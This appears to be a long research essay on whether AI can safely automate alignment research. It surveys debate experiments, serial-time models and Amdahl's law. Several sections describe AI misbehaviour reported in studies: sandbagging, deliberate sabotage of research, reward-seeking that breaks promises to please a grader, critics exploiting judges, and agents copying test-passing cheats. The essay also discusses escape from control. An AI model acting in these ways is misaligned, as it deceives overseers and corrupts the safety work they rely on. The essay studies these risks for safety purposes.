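Ten AI forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, while ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6. Adding more AI forecasters would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones, compared with five for people.

AI models that judge other models' work have the same problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors reached 0.97 in panels of copies of one model, and mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge panel from five small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Better models may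 not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer.

None of these experiments involved alignment research, where the correlation could be higher or lower. But they suggest that a company can't get an independent second opinion simply by asking another AI. A company could instead base its assessment on a few key studies, which would be easier to compare, but it would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone.

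### Using AI to help people check

The idea behind scalable oversight is that AI might help people judge research they can't judge unaided. An AI can split a hard question into easier ones, imitate a careful expert's judgments at greater speed, or criticise another AI's work. Researchers have most directly tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hope that recognising a good objection is easier than thinking of one.

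The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the answers.

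| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The AI judges had mixed results, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in diverse panels, which is another reason to want judges with different blind spots.

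Debate can also be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a stronger Gemini model was trained on a weaker one's marks for its answers to mathematics problems. When the judge worked alone, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its marks kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each answer largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

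Accuracy also stayed near its highest level as training went on, which matters more for alignment research. In an area with no known answers, researchers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall, so they need a method that is safe to leave running. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They think such failures are probably the default unless researchers restrict the debaters, and they acknowledge that such a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point. That would be a serious handicap in an argument about whether a superintelligence is safe.

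In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three pairs, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test whether the pattern holds for work without checkable answers.

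Mathematical results also show that, in some versions of debate, an efficient procedure needs only a few human judgments to catch a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check. Its guarantees then depend on how often they make mistakes and how often the check would pass a false claim even when carried out correctly. We don't have good estimates of these rates for a question such as whether we can learn anything about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one.

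Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using these methods for a safety assessment. First, when a hard judgment is split into parts, some of the parts are still hard to judge, although splitting helps if each part is easier than the whole. Second, existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another, as they are for the ten studies. The experiments on debate don't address the second obstacle, since each involves a single claim that is either true or false.

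### Training on work that people can check

Developers could also train an AI on tasks with checkable answers and hope that its skill carries over to tasks without them. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. People could then train for the harder task without judging it, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that they would still have to judge it to find out whether the training had worked.

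Carlsmith suggests a partial solution. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If its skill carries over, they have some reason to think that training on level 2 will carry over to level 3. Wen and colleagues studied a related question in an experiment where a weak model supervised a strong one. Carlsmith's approach is most convincing when the problems differ only in difficulty. A safety case is a different kind of task from a physics problem, so good results in physics are weaker evidence about it.

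AI's ability to write well is weak evidence that its skills carry over to tasks where feedback is unreliable. People sometimes cite it as evidence because nobody can give exact criteria for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are quite good at judging writing, so models have probably learned it from direct feedback.

Tasks with checkable answers can still teach the wrong skill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined cases where models answered difficult science problems correctly without the reasoning the problems were meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that must contain the answer, when the problem called for mathematical analysis. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Checking for incorrect steps didn't work well either, because every step of a shortcut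 can be correct. Only about 42% of the solutions flagged by such a checker were shortcuts. A model that has learned to find answers this way may be little help with questions that have no answer to search for.

Better tools for looking inside models would help. If researchers could tell that an AI was trying to find the truth, and not just something reviewers would accept, they would have good reason to trust work they couldn't fully check. Current tools are far from being able to show this, but Carlsmith thinks even ruling out certain kinds of deception would be useful.

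### Automating the experiments first

To address the problem as a whole, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first. Developers would then use a very large amount of this research to find out which methods help people judge conceptual research, and only after that rely on AI to do conceptual research.

Many of the experiments he has in mind use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether debate helps those people notice the mistakes. They could also ask for forecasts of events that happened after a model's training data ends. Automated researchers could run thousands of variations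 on such experiments and suggest new ones.

Researchers have carried out parts of this plan. The debate experiments are tests of this kind, and Wen and colleagues have shown that agents can improve a supervision method when they have a score to aim for. No experiment has yet taken the final step of using methods developed this way to get reliable conceptual alignment research from an AI. People would also have to judge, without a clear test, whether a method that works on string theory or planted mistakes will work on a safety case. The plan reduces the conceptual work that people have to judge unaided, but it can't remove all of it.

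Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers can't improve a model's score on a failure that nobody has discovered or built a benchmark for. A failure too rare to matter in today's models could also be dangerous in later ones. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a full test. Both would let researchers use experiments for some work that now relies on argument.

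Carlsmith's plan also needs time between the automation of empirical research and the arrival of dangerous AI. In the example with equal tenfold speed-ups, the whole automated phase lasts six months. In that time, people would have to find out which checking methods work, use them to get sound conceptual research, and apply the results to the next model.

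## Research steps that cannot be done in parallel

The steps of Carlsmith's plan have to happen in order, so extra researchers do little to shorten the time they take, which is called serial time. W leaves out serial time, so W is the same 1,400 researcher-years of preparation whether 200 people do the work in seven years or, with AI help, in two and a half.

### The case that alignment needs consecutive years

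*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) raised this problem long before AI could do any research. FAI is "friendly AI", the term Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses for AI that keeps good goals. He thought friendly AI would take more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, while people could assemble unfriendly AI from many separately developed pieces. Unfriendly AI would also gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth brings more people and computers to both projects, so on this argument it helps unfriendly AI more. He tentatively concluded that slower growth would be good news, and said he would prefer a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

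Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, illustrated the idea with numbers in 2022. Suppose that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Even if people work on these four in parallel, the job takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the divisible person-years. In the remaining 24 years, 200 researchers would contribute a W of 4,800 researcher-years, almost five times what the job requires, and still fail.

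Soares called this a toy model and thought that most real research lies between the two extremes. Many people can study the behavior of existing systems at the same time, but finding the right concepts for a theory is hard to divide among them. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought depended on one person reworking the basic ideas for years. He also believed that fields often advance when a new generation learns a flawed set of concepts and is young enough to see past them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join once the danger is obvious. Soares had also tried several ways to save serial time by getting leading researchers to combine their efforts, and none had worked.

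The 25-year figure is a guess, and Soares himself considered it optimistic. General relativity and algebraic geometry are also hand-picked cases, so we can't infer from them how much of alignment research is similar.

### Objections to the argument

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2013 that the argument needed five separate claims to be true. These included the claims that a theory of stable goals would determine whether AI was safe, and that the main difficulty in finding one was serial depth. He gave each claim less than even odds and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if you split it into enough conditions. He thought the main question was whether friendly AI depends on hard insights that are difficult to divide among researchers, and he put the odds that it does at between two and four to one.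 Part of this dispute was about economic growth, which also affects war, education and government. Those effects matter less when AI speeds up the research directly.

Christiano returned to the subject in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Asked what would happen if all AI research, including safety research, went 20% faster, he said it would not matter much for alignment and would mostly "just accelerate the time at which everything happens". This matches the case of equal speed-ups in the earlier model. He did not discuss serial steps there, but he said he would accept a world with twice as many AI researchers if half of them cared about the long term, even though it would leave less time to think about alignment. Rob Bensinger, who reposted the exchange in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*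 (2019), disagreed and would treat faster progress across the board as bad news.

A commenter on Soares's post raised a different objection, noting that all the examples of serial work were mathematical or theoretical. The commenter argued that engineering is much easier to divide up, citing the rapid technological progress of wartime. Another commenter replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle, but that a large workforce could take over once somebody did.

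Events since then give both commenters some support. Much of today's alignment research is experimental, and Chen and colleagues' agents made progress on ten failures by trying many methods in parallel. But OpenAI's chief scientist still says there is no satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. If safety depends on that theory, the serial work may have barely begun. Carlsmith cautiously hopes that an expert-level AI researcher can be trustworthy without it, in which case humans can leave most of the serial work to the AI.

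### AI researchers that think faster

A field can hire more researchers but can't make them think much faster, whereas AI could increase both the number of researchers and their speed. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that if everyone becomes more productive while the population stays the same, one person can do work in a single career that several people would otherwise have shared. Research then becomes more sequential, so economic growth has an effect like extra time. This effect is probably small for people, since a driverless car, for example, saves a researcher about an hour a day, but it could be very large for AI.

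If the work were pure thought, an AI that did 15 years of human thinking per calendar year would finish one of Soares's 25-year pieces in 20 months. Some of this speed would come from longer hours. An AI that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour week, so it would need to think only about 3.6 times as fast as a person.

Capabilities research speeds up during the same period, so we need to compare the two. Let v be the number of human years of consecutive thought that an AI gets through in a calendar year. With T, K and c as before, the serial thinking time available before AI becomes dangerous is

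**T + K·(v/c)**

This is the formula for W with v in place of a. It omits R because extra researchers don't help. The table uses K = 5 and c = 10. Automation begins after two years on the short timeline and after ten on the long one.

| Serial speed of AI thought (v) | Years of consecutive thought, short | Years of consecutive thought, long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
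| 46 | 25 | 33 |

Without AI help, the short timeline would have lasted seven years and allowed seven years of consecutive thought. Thinking 15 times as fast allows more than that, but research that needs 25 years of consecutive thought fits only if v reaches 46. If v is below c, there is less time for serial thinking than there would have been without AI, even if running many agents keeps W the same.

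Faster thinking should speed up capabilities research too. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and much less serial time than today's, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress on algorithms than today's companies do should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. Increasing v will therefore probably also raise c, so the ratio will rise by less than v does.

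Hardware limits how fast a single AI can think. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example in which producing a token takes about 200 matrix multiplications in a row, each lasting at least 100 microseconds if the hardware is used efficiently. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about nine times as fast as a person reading 250 words a minute. The example describes older hardware, and faster chips or different designs could raise the speed, but running more copies of the model would not. Turning tokens per second into a value for v is also hard, because nobody knows how many tokens of reasoning equal a day of a good theorist's thought.

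A fast AI must also sustain one line of thought for a long time. Twenty-five years is about 6,000 working days, but OpenAI's automated research intern handles well-defined tasks that would take a person a few days at most. Agents can leave notes for their successors, but it is unclear whether thousands of short tasks in a row would produce a new theory. New models might serve as Soares's new generation of researchers, arriving within months instead of decades. They would have to approach the problem differently from earlier models, though, and so far agents tend to converge on the same ideas.

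### Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Even a very fast thinker sometimes has to wait. Amdahl's law, which comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work in the 1960s, gives the effect on the whole job. If s is the share of the original time that does not speed up, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

**speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)**

With s = 10% and k = 100, the speed-up is ninefold, as in the earlier example in which agents took over 90% of the work. Raising k to 1,000 increases it only to 9.9, and no value of k can raise it above 10. Cutting s to 5% while keeping k at 100 helps much more, giving a speed-up of almost 17. Research that would take humans 25 years takes 20 months at 15 times human speed, but four years if 10% of the original time is waiting that can't be sped up.

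*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, treating the new ideas a person has to supply as the serial share of the work. It also mentions the more hopeful Gustafson's law, which is based on the observation that people with more computing power often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Alignment researchers could likewise use thousands of agents to test more models and more kinds of failure in the same six months. That would improve the evidence but would not produce a result any sooner if it depends on a long sequence of steps.

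Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps are indispensable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relaxes this assumption in a formula for how much research is possible with unlimited computing power when people still have to do some of the tasks:

**maximum research = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))**

L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the maximum research output is ten times what people could produce alone, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is a hundred times. σ is probably low for the parts of alignment research that require judgment, because running more experiments can't replace deciding what they show.

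#### Training runs and experiments

To learn how a model behaves after three months of training, researchers have to train it for three months. They can run many such experiments at once, but four that each depend on the result of the last take a year. Even short experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 30 methods for every failure. If they all used the full 48 hours, each attempt took about 1.6 hours, including half an hour of training. An agent that thought infinitely fast would have finished the attempts only about three times as quickly.

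Some questions about alignment need longer experiments than this. For example, the only way to find out whether Chen and colleagues' improvements would survive a lot of further training is to do that training.

#### Human review

People also have to read results, argue about them and decide what to do next. Adding reviewers gets more papers read, but it doesn't make one careful reading much shorter. Suppose each major decision takes people two weeks and depends on the one before. They can make about 130 such decisions in five years of unassisted progress, but only 13 if AI compresses the same progress into six months. If both fields speed up equally, W is unchanged, but people have a tenth as many chances to notice a mistake and change course.

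Agents can take over some of the sequential work in alignment research. Anthropic gave the shortage of human researchers' time as one reason to automate work on measurable alignment failures. People had been proposing a method, running the experiment, and then checking that the fix worked elsewhere without damaging the model's abilities. Agents can do most of this when benchmarks can measure the results. If there are no benchmarks, taking people out of the process means trusting the agents to judge the results.

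Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that science and technology have begun to advance faster than people can make sense of them, which is how he defines the singularity. He describes an AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing, and improved its result twice along the way. The proof checker Lean accepted the final version, so mathematicians can rely on the proof before they understand it. No program can check in the same way whether a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals is true of a real model.

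#### Agreement among institutions

Companies and governments may have to agree on what counts as safe enough, and they move at human speed. Wei Dai, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gave an example in which society's slow pace matters even though no research step is serial. In it, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people do 10 units a year on the first and one on the second. Without growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it is about 35 years away. The ratio between the two efforts is the same, but society has about 65 fewer years to notice the problem and shift effort to friendly AI. Growth might make such a shift more likely in any given year, but Dai doubted that this would make up for the lost time.

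AI could speed up part of this work by drafting agreements, modeling their effects and helping to verify them. But legislatures would still need to vote, and rivals would still need to find out whether they could trust one another.

### A ceiling on how many researchers are useful at once

Even when research can be divided among people, adding more of them has limits. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that economists' usual models overlook these limits, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them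 and test them, probably over several rounds. Adding a second team also helps little if it does the same work as the first.

He therefore adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", which means whatever lets people or AIs divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could test many changes at once. So are Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents. At any moment, this technology sets a limit on how many researchers can do useful work, and adding more beyond that limit achieves nothing. Once AI has automated research, Trammell sees three possible cases:

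- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour and computing power grows. The limit then makes no difference, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research inputs. Progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

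Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. A similar experiment in alignment would be valuable because it would show when additional agents stop raising a. It would be easiest to run on problems with a clear score, which are probably also the easiest to divide among agents.

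Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how many can work together. Their similarity is also a weakness. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. In the long run he expects developers to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a model is much easier to alter than a brain.

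### Does this slow alignment more than capabilities?

Serial steps reduce W only if they slow alignment research more than capabilities research. A commenter on Soares's post asked whether capabilities research might also have serial steps. If it does, extra work on its parallel steps would not bring dangerous AI much closer.

Training runs are the clearest serial step in capabilities research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time AI needs to complete one loop of self-improvement its "generation time". He shows that progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If dangerous AI is four generations away and each takes at least three months, it can't arrive in less than a year, however many researchers work on it. In that year, AI working at 15 times human speed could do 15 years of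 consecutive thinking about alignment. Theory, which Soares considered the most serial kind of alignment research, also needs the fewest experiments, so faster thinking should shorten it most.

Human review, by contrast, slows alignment research more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often accept a change because it raised a score, and leave the explanation for later. New alignment theory is the work people most need to understand before relying on it. Suppose human judgment takes up 10% of the time in alignment research before automation and 2% in capabilities research, and AI makes everything else 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, alignment research becomes 9 times faster and capabilities research 34 times faster. In the example with 200 researchers and two years before automation, W falls from 1,400 to about 670. The 10% and 2% are invented, and a shortage of computing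 power could slow capabilities research much more than this example assumes.

Human judgment therefore seems to be the serial step most likely to hold alignment back, more than the long private thinking that worried Soares. A company can decide how much this matters by choosing when to start its next training run. If it starts as soon as the chips are free, its reviewers will fall further behind with each generation. Waiting for the reviewers to finish slows capabilities research to their pace.

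## Relying on AI researchers that may themselves be misaligned

Human review would slow alignment research less if AI researchers could judge one another's results. But people would then have to trust those AI researchers, and alignment research is partly meant to find out whether an AI deserves trust, so the plan looks circular.

Relying on AI researchers that may be misaligned is less circular than it looks, because people need to trust an AI only as far as they can't check its work. A mathematician can check a proof from a known liar and accept it if it is correct. The AI that does the research can also be weaker than the AI it helps to align. Carlsmith points out that if people need a lot of AI help to build an alignment MVP (a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher), that help has to come from something other than an alignment MVP. The plan has to start with a system that is useful enough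 to make progress and safe enough to use before anyone has solved the whole alignment problem.

### Sabotage, withheld work and pleasing the grader

If a misaligned AI researcher is scheming, it might sabotage its research by deliberately adding flaws, or withhold good work that it could have done (sandbagging). An AI can also do bad research without any long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that handles only the test cases, training a model on the questions it will be tested on, or playing down problems in their results.

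Sabotage is the most dangerous of these because the AI would choose flaws that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Scientists have a good record of judging experiments, but Carlsmith points out that they have rarely had to deal with sabotage. Their record is therefore weaker evidence that they could judge a scheming AI's work.

Withheld work is less of a problem when people can recognise good work, because they can reward it in training and an AI that holds back will get lower rewards. Carlsmith leaves open whether this is enough to prevent sandbagging on tasks people can check. On other tasks, people may not know that better work was possible.

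Scheming would probably harm alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment research could expose or correct the schemer. Suppose an AI could make both fields ten times faster but holds back on alignment, so that *a* is only 2. In the earlier example with 200 researchers and two years of work before automation, W falls from 1,400 researcher-years to 600. People would at least see that progress was slow. If the AI sabotaged the research instead, they might believe they had all 1,400 researcher-years of sound work and therefore release a dangerous model.

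A schemer might have some reason to hold back capabilities research as well, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. Carlsmith expects that an AI that escaped human control would eventually have to solve this alignment problem. The problem could slow capabilities research somewhat, but it could also lead the AI to do excellent alignment research and use the results to give its successor the wrong goals.

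An AI that only wants to please its grader does bad work wherever the grader rewards the wrong thing. This happens more often in alignment research, where good measures of quality are scarce, so such an AI can do worse work there even though it has no special motive to.

### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

AI is already useful for research inside AI companies. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in September, up from under 1% in February. He also describes scheming as a new kind of insider threat, and a scheming model could do more harm the more research it leads. The plan depends on whether AI can take on the rest of alignment research while people can still use it safely.

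There are good reasons to think automated alignment research can make up for short timelines. AI systems well below superintelligence are easier to test and contain than superintelligent ones, and people can understand more of what they do. Developers can also run many copies of these systems, so they might get a great deal of research from them.

A short timeline could make AI researchers less likely to be misaligned. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If the first AI systems that can do expert-level research arrive soon, developers will probably have built them with similar methods, so those systems may not scheme either. A longer timeline gives developers more time to adopt new methods whose effects on a model's goals are unknown.

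Scheming also takes abilities that an AI may not need for research. A schemer has to understand its own situation, make plans, and care about outcomes far beyond its current task. Alignment research as a whole has a distant goal, but an agent that runs one experiment doesn't need to pursue it. Developers could give agents limited tasks and reward each sensible step instead of whatever leads to a distant result.

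On the pessimistic view, any AI that can do serious science at the level of top humans will scheme by default. Carlsmith, who doesn't hold this view, describes two arguments for it. One is that such science requires an AI to understand its situation and plan towards long-term goals, and that any AI that does both will scheme unless somebody prevents it. The other is that an AI doing serious science will start to reflect on what it really wants, find that its goals differ from those of humans, and decide to take control.

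These arguments imply that non-scheming AI can't do certain kinds of science, and recent results make that harder to believe. Hobbhahn mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that a computer verified the result. Either that model was scheming or AI can do expert-level mathematics without scheming. The second seems more likely to me, because a proof requires no knowledge of AI companies and no plans for the world outside the problem.

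An AI that does alignment research for months, studying how the next model's training might go wrong, has to know a lot about AI training, including its own, and plan far ahead. The pessimistic arguments are therefore most plausible for long-running conceptual research, which is also the hardest for people to check.

### What training does to a model's motives

If the first expert-level AI researchers resemble current models, they may have the motives that current training produces. Much of the 2026 evidence concerns reward-seeking, which means doing what the model expects its grader to reward, even when users or developers want something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes reward-seeking from scheming and treats it as one of several related motives. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for its current task, while a schemer has a hidden objective that may lie far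 in the future. The two can overlap, since a schemer might please its grader to avoid being changed.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

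The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also sided more with the grader on coding style as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. These results come from coding tasks and models without safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

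*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the details and amount of its training.

If a model does seek reward, good results on alignment tests are weaker evidence that it is aligned, because it would try to score well on those tests too. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour might only teach such a model what people reward in particular settings. The model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive either.

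#### Why reward-seeking might spread

These experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. This can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Even so, a trait that tended to occur in good actions became more common, and one that tended to occur in bad actions became rarer.

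*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one batch of training reinforces a behaviour:

**Δθ = κη · π · Ā**

Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those attempts score, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour in 10% of attempts gets ten times as much reinforcement as one in 1% with the same Ā, and a behaviour that never occurs gets none.

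Reward-seeking may have an advantage because it is useful in so many tasks. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick specific to one kind helps only with that kind, but working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety in the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

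This is a problem because varied training is also a standard way to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. The same training can spread honesty if honest attempts score better, but that requires a grader that can recognise dishonesty. Better graders are therefore valuable even before anyone knows a model's motives.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Automated researchers often work in teams and build on one another's results, which can spread bad habits as well as good ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by passing the test in a way the instructions forbade.

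In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

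The agents didn't need a hidden goal to behave this way. Vaid suggests that they took acceptance as permission, and that the record also showed them a method that worked. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

Some findings are more hopeful. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. Warnings from honest agents also sharply reduced cheating when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

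Replacing agents between tasks may help too. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared.

In alignment research, the equivalent of the faulty test is a flawed benchmark. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, but the rate in one small team may not predict the rate in a much larger one. If a flawed benchmark accepts one bad method, hundreds of agents could copy it, and their results would share the same error.

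### Three ways to get useful research

Carlsmith describes three ways to automate alignment research safely despite the possibility of scheming. In the simplest, scheming doesn't arise in the first AI systems capable of the work. Developers can make this more likely by using agents with limited tasks and short-term goals, but they would still need evidence that scheming is absent before relying on this.

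If scheming arises by default, developers might detect and prevent it. They can look for signs of it in the model's behaviour and internal workings. AI systems too weak to be alignment MVPs can help with both detection and prevention. The work on training pressures is at an early stage, but it could eventually let developers remove the cause of scheming instead of correcting each symptom.

The remaining option is to use AI that may be scheming, but only for work that people can check thoroughly. Developers would also need ways to stop the AI from withholding its best work and from doing harm in other ways. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks developers should first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities. If they do try it, he wants it to be temporary, to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems.

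AI helps less if it is restricted to checkable work. Suppose four-fifths of alignment research is checkable and AI makes that part ten times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Alignment research overall then becomes 3.6 times faster. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster, W is about 760 researcher-years in the earlier example, compared with 1,400 when AI speeds up all the work. That is still more than the 500 researcher-years without AI help, and the checkable research might make it safe to automate some of the rest.

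Developers can combine these approaches. They might use simple agents for routine experiments, use less trusted models under strong checks, and leave the final safety decision to people. Even a finding that a model is scheming is useful, as evidence for stopping or slowing down.

### Using each generation to align the next

People don't have to go from current models to an aligned superintelligence in one step. Each generation of AI could help to align a slightly more capable one:

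1. People study the current model and decide which work they can trust it with.
2. The model does alignment research and helps to prepare training data and tests for its successor.
3. Developers train the successor, then use the tests and the current model's help to decide whether it is aligned well enough.
4. If it is, the successor takes over the research and the process starts again.

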